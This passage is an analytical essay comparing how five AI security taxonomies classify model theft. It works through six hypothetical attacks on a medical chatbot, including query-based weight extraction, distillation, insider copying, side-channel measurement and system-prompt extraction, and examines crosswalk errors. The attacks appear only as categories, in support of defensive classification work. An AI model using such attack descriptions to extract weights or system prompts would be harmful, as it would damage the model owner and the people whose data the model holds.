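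Cisco's written criticisms are more informative. The company finds that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't look far enough ahead, that NIST's taxonomy offers little help with day-to-day operations, and that OWASP's top tens are too short and too general to give a full picture. The complaint about ATLAS seems a little harsh, since MITRE also accepts techniques that have worked only in research. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author of the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, is listed there under Cisco, so the company isn't an outside critic of that taxonomy.

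Chang and colleagues include model theft among the subjects that NIST's taxonomy covers, but they don't mention that the taxonomy leaves out the theft of a weight file, which is the gap that matters most for model theft.

Cisco's framework lists model theft as a separate objective, Model Theft / Extraction (OB-010), which includes API Query Stealing (10.1.1), Weight Reconstruction (10.1.2), Sensitive Data Reconstruction (10.1.3) and Model Inversion. The last two reveal something about the training data. If an attacker used a face-recognition model to reconstruct a patient's face, the framework would classify this as model theft, even though nobody had copied the model and the patient was the main victim. Membership inference, a closely related attack, is under Data Privacy Violations (OB-008).

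The framework's numbering is also inconsistent. OB-002 is Jailbreak (getting round a model's restrictions) in the full list, but data theft in an example in the body of the same report. OB-005 is Persistence in the list and System Manipulation in the text. These mismatches look like leftovers from an earlier draft, but a security team that copied the code from the example would record a data theft as a jailbreak.

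### Six cases in five schemes

Six things that could happen to the medical company show how far the schemes differ:

- An attacker works out the weights of the chatbot's last layer by sending it queries.
- A competitor trains its own model on 200,000 of the chatbot's answers.
- The contractor copies the weight file.
- Somebody with a probe next to a chip recovers weights from its electromagnetic signals.
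- A user gets the chatbot to print its system prompt.
- A malicious software package sends the weight file to an outsider.

The placements below apply each scheme's definitions to cases the scheme itself doesn't classify, and some are debatable. The ATLAS codes for prompt extraction and supply-chain compromise come from Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, an earlier scheme that lists matching entries in ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list.

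| Case | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP's 2026 list | AI Exchange | Cisco's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered by queries | Model Extraction (031) | Several: T0040, T0024.002, T0048.004 | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | Model exfiltration | Two: 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 |
| Distillation campaign | Model Extraction (031), on a loose reading | Several: T0040, T0024.002, T0048.004 | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | Model exfiltration | 10.1.1, perhaps also 18.2.1 |
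| Insider copies the weights | No home | Two: T0025, T0048.004 | No clear home | Development-time or runtime model leak | OB-010 by its title, but no technique |
| Side-channel measurement | Model Extraction (031) | T0048.004 for the loss, no clear home for the method | Unclear | Runtime model leak | Perhaps 10.1.2 |
| System-prompt extraction | Prompt Extraction (035) | T0056 | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) | Disclosure in output | 8.4.1, perhaps also 15.1.24 |
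| Malicious package sends weights out | No home | Several: T0010, T0025, T0048.004 | Supply Chain (LLM04) | Two: generic supply-chain threats, model leak | 9.3.1, plus a separate supply-chain list |

The insider's theft is the hardest to classify. It fits the title of Cisco's objective, but none of the techniques under that objective describes opening a file and copying it. The nearest entry, Insufficient Access Controls (14.1.2), is under a different objective and describes a weakness in the company's security rather than the contractor's action. Cisco's earlier taxonomy, which was shorter and had broader categories, covered this case better because it defined model theft as unauthorised copying or extraction, possibly "by a malicious insider or external threat actor".

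Cisco's two entries for query-based theft overlap because one is defined by the method and the other by the result. Recovering the last layer through an API is both API Query Stealing and Weight Reconstruction. A competitor who distils the chatbot uses the API but doesn't reconstruct the weights, while the person with the probe reconstructs the weights without using the API. Two analysts could easily file the last-layer attack under different entries, and both would be following the framework. The distillation campaign might also count as Abuse of APIs for Mass Automation (18.2.1), which belongs to a third group of offences, alongside spam and scams.

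The side-channel measurement fits NIST's list of extraction methods but not its definition, so an analyst who read only the definition would leave the case out. OWASP's 2025 list mentioned side channels under Unbounded Consumption, but it is unclear whether the 2026 entry still covers them.

The five schemes come closest to agreement on system-prompt extraction. Each has a category where it can go, and none counts it as model theft. They differ more on what kind of information the prompt is. NIST and Cisco treat its loss as a breach of privacy. The Exchange calls it "augmentation data", as it does retrieved documents. The Exchange's matrix has no separate row for such data, so the best match is Disclosure in output, which is listed under the confidentiality of training data. In Cisco's framework, a prompt containing details of a contract might also belong under Confidential Data (15.1.24),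 one of the framework's 25 kinds of harmful content.

Even within OWASP, people seem to differ about prompts. The Exchange's introduction says the language-model top ten leaves out "the security of prompts", but the top ten has had an entry on leaked system prompts since the 2025 edition. The introduction may be referring to the secrecy of users' questions, or the sentence may be out of date.

Cisco has too many categories that fit the malicious package. Its main framework has an entry for malicious packages, and its separate list of 22 supply-chain threats has three more entries that could reasonably apply: malicious packages again, unauthorised exfiltration of data, and "model extraction or weight reconstruction". Chang and colleagues say that every threat in this list maps back to the main framework, but an analyst who followed those links might reach Supply Chain Compromise from one entry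 and Model Theft from another.

The schemes also differ in how they handle an attack that belongs in several places. Cisco assigns each technique to one main objective, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques serve others too. NIST's index lists the attack more than once. Prompt injection appears under four of the five headings for generative systems, always with the code 018, because the same technique can serve different goals. But model poisoning has three codes: 011 where it harms availability, 026 where it harms integrity, and 051 where it comes through the supply chain. Someone counting incidents by code would therefore count a prompt injection with two effects once, but a model poisoning with two effects twice.

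### Standards and treaties

An international standard could settle some of these differences, at least for companies that have to follow it. OWASP describes the Exchange's summary of threats as completely aligned with ISO/IEC 27090, an AI security standard to which the Exchange contributed. If so, the ISO standard should, like the Exchange, allow for the contractor's theft. But "aligned" may only mean that the two documents don't contradict each other, and people involved in both have an interest in saying they match.

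The Exchange's editors also planned to map its threats to other schemes, including NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and the work of ETSI (a European standards body), before the summer of 2026.

Laws sort attacks by what a person was allowed to do. Chang and colleagues connect their framework to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that requires its members to criminalize acts including illegal access to computer systems (Article 2), interference with data (Article 4) and interference with systems (Article 5). They use the convention to discuss goal hijacking, but applying it to model theft is more revealing.

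An intruder who breaks into the storage server fits the article on illegal access. The contractor is a harder case because the company gave him the password, so a court might have to decide whether he exceeded his permission. A competitor who pays for an account and asks ordinary medical questions hardly fits any of the three articles. None of these thieves necessarily alters data, so Article 4 doesn't help much. This is a rough reading, since countries write the treaty into their own laws differently. Still, the treaty separates people whom ATLAS would record under the same loss, AI Intellectual Property Theft.

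### How crosswalks are made, and how they mislead

A crosswalk is a table that translates the categories of one taxonomy into those of another. To make one, somebody reads the definition of each category in the first taxonomy, finds the nearest category in the second, and writes down its code. A careful crosswalk also records whether the two categories mean the same thing, one is broader than the other, they partly overlap, or the second taxonomy has no suitable match. Without that last option, even categories that have no real counterpart are given a match.

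Cisco's earlier taxonomy contains a crosswalk. For the entries closest to theft, it gives:

| Cisco's earlier category | OWASP's 2025 list | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model Theft | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | ML Intellectual Property Theft (T0048.004) |
| IP Theft | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | ML Intellectual Property Theft (T0048.004) |
| Exfiltration from ML application | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025) |
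| Meta Prompt Extraction | System Prompt Leakage (LLM07) | LLM Meta Prompt Extraction (T0056) |

The first line conflicts with OWASP's own placement of model extraction through an API, which is under Unbounded Consumption (LLM10 in the 2025 edition). Cisco maps denial of service and inflated costs to that entry, but not theft. A crosswalk is supposed to show where the other scheme puts an attack, even if Cisco's choice may be more sensible. A developer who followed this one would read OWASP's advice on sensitive information and miss its advice to restrict log-probabilities.

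The first two lines also can't be reversed, because Model Theft and IP Theft (which covers patents, copyrighted material and trade secrets) lead to the same two codes. If a partner sends the medical company a report marked T0048.004, the company can't tell from the crosswalk which of Cisco's categories to use. T0048.004 also describes only the loss, so converting a record of the contractor's theft with this table would remove the information about how he did it.

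The worst errors come from matching a broad category with a narrow one. Suppose an insurer has 100 incidents filed under Unbounded Consumption, of which 60 are outages, 30 are inflated bills and 10 are copied models. If a crosswalk maps that category to NIST's Model Extraction, the insurer will report 100 thefts, and if it maps the category to NIST's code for attacks that waste energy and time, the insurer will report none. Recording both codes is more honest, but the insurer would still have to reread the incidents to tell which code fits each one.

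OWASP says the 2026 edition maps its risks to NIST, ATLAS and other schemes. Any good mapping has to place Unbounded Consumption under more than one NIST heading, because NIST classes resource exhaustion as a loss of availability and model copying as a loss of privacy.

Translating in the other direction loses the narrower name, though it looks safer because every case of query-based extraction does belong under Unbounded Consumption. Anyone who then translates the result into a third scheme has to guess again. If each of two such steps preserves the right meaning 80% of the time, only about 64% of records would still have it after both, assuming the errors are independent and don't cancel out.

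Renumbering between editions causes further errors. Cisco's crosswalk gives most OWASP codes with the year but lists data poisoning as "LLM04", without one. In the 2026 edition, that code refers to Supply Chain. An attentive reader can tell which entry is meant from the name beside the code, but a program that looks up only the number cannot.

People can even disagree about what happened to a category between two editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says the 2025 edition dropped model theft, while the security company SecureLayer7 says OWASP merged it into another entry. Both descriptions are fair, but they would lead to different crosswalks. A crosswalk based on the first would list model theft as having no equivalent in the 2025 edition, while one based on the second would map it to LLM10. A chart of thefts over the years would therefore either stop in 2024 or continue under a much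 broader heading.

Direct translation also becomes a lot of work as schemes multiply. Every pair needs its own crosswalk, so *n* schemes need

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

of them. Five schemes need ten, and each new edition of one scheme means revising four. A common hub reduces the work, because each scheme needs only one crosswalk to the hub. OpenCRE, another OWASP project, is a catalogue of security requirements that links standards in this way. A hub's own categories then have to be at least as fine as those it connects. If the hub had a single entry for model theft, the contractor and the competitor would go in under different codes and come out under the same one.

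### What a company buys

Suppose the medical company assigns each risk on its list to a department. If the list puts model theft under excessive use, it will probably go to the people who run the API, and they will buy rate limits, which do nothing to stop the contractor. If the list puts it under data breach, the security staff will restrict and log access to the weight file, which does nothing to stop the competitor. If the list puts it under supply chain, the company would check its software packages, which would stop neither of them.

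An invented example shows what leaving a threat off a company's list could cost. Suppose a competitor has a 20% chance of copying the company's chatbot this year, which would cost the company $1 million, and an insider has a 2% chance of taking the weights, which would cost $5 million. The expected losses are $200,000 and $100,000. A rate limit that halves the risk of copying saves $100,000 on average, and access controls that prevent four-fifths of the insider risk save $80,000. If each measure costs $50,000, the company should buy both. But if its list includes only excessive use, nobody will calculate the savings from access controls.

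A hospital that classifies model theft as a privacy risk might assign it to a privacy officer, who would collect less patient data and delete it sooner. Those steps are worth taking anyway, but they don't make the model harder to steal.

OWASP provides a short table in the Exchange that matches general concerns to suitable defences. Its seven areas include governance, sensitive data exposure, supply chains and runtime abuse, but not model theft. Somebody who started there would find rate limits under runtime abuse and security for the development environment under the development lifecycle, but not the controls for keeping a running model's weights secret, which the Exchange lists elsewhere. The full matrix has three entries for model theft, so the company would do better to start with the matrix.

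A good security team will ask how a theft could happen before it buys anything, whatever heading a taxonomy puts the theft under. The heading matters most in a company without such a team, or where an auditor checks only that each listed risk has a defence next to it.

### One scheme or several

The main argument for a common scheme is that people could pool what they know. An industry group can't tell whether insider thefts are increasing if half its members record them as data breaches and the rest have no category for them. Buyers could also compare suppliers more easily, and a regulator could ask everyone the same question. Chang and colleagues suggest adding fields based on Cisco's framework to STIX, a standard format that security teams' computers already use to exchange threat reports. Because programs process these reports, senders and recipients need to define terms such as "theft"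 in the same way.

OWASP makes a similar complaint in the Exchange about the "complexity, inconsistency, fragmentation and incompleteness" of existing guidance. Cisco and OWASP have each responded by building a scheme meant to unify the others. But each new scheme, however good, gives readers more to translate, and a sixth would raise the number of pairs of schemes from ten to 15.

Keeping more than one taxonomy also makes sense because researchers, security teams and start-ups need different things from a taxonomy. A single scheme meant to satisfy all of them would probably be long, and most people would go on using a summary.

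A common scheme would also spread its mistakes to everyone who used it. The 2006 classification by Barreno and colleagues had no category for a loss of confidentiality. If governments and companies had adopted it as their only standard, they might have taken much longer to start recording model theft. With several schemes in use, someone who checks a second one may notice what the first leaves out. Anyone who looked up the contractor in NIST's taxonomy and then in ATLAS would notice such a gap.

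Agreeing on which facts to record may be more useful than agreeing on categories. An incident report could state what the thief took, how they reached it, what access they already had, whether they altered anything and who was harmed. In the contractor's case, it would record that he used his own password to copy a weight file from a storage server, changed nothing, and harmed the company and possibly its patients. From these facts, an analyst can work out the ATLAS codes, see that NIST has none, and classify the theft under a future taxonomy. The analyst couldn't recover the facts from the code "LLM06" alone.

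Companies may be reluctant to share this much detail about a theft, and two people could still disagree over whether a distilled model counts as something the competitor "took". But the analyst could see what they disagreed about, which is difficult when each side has sent only a code.
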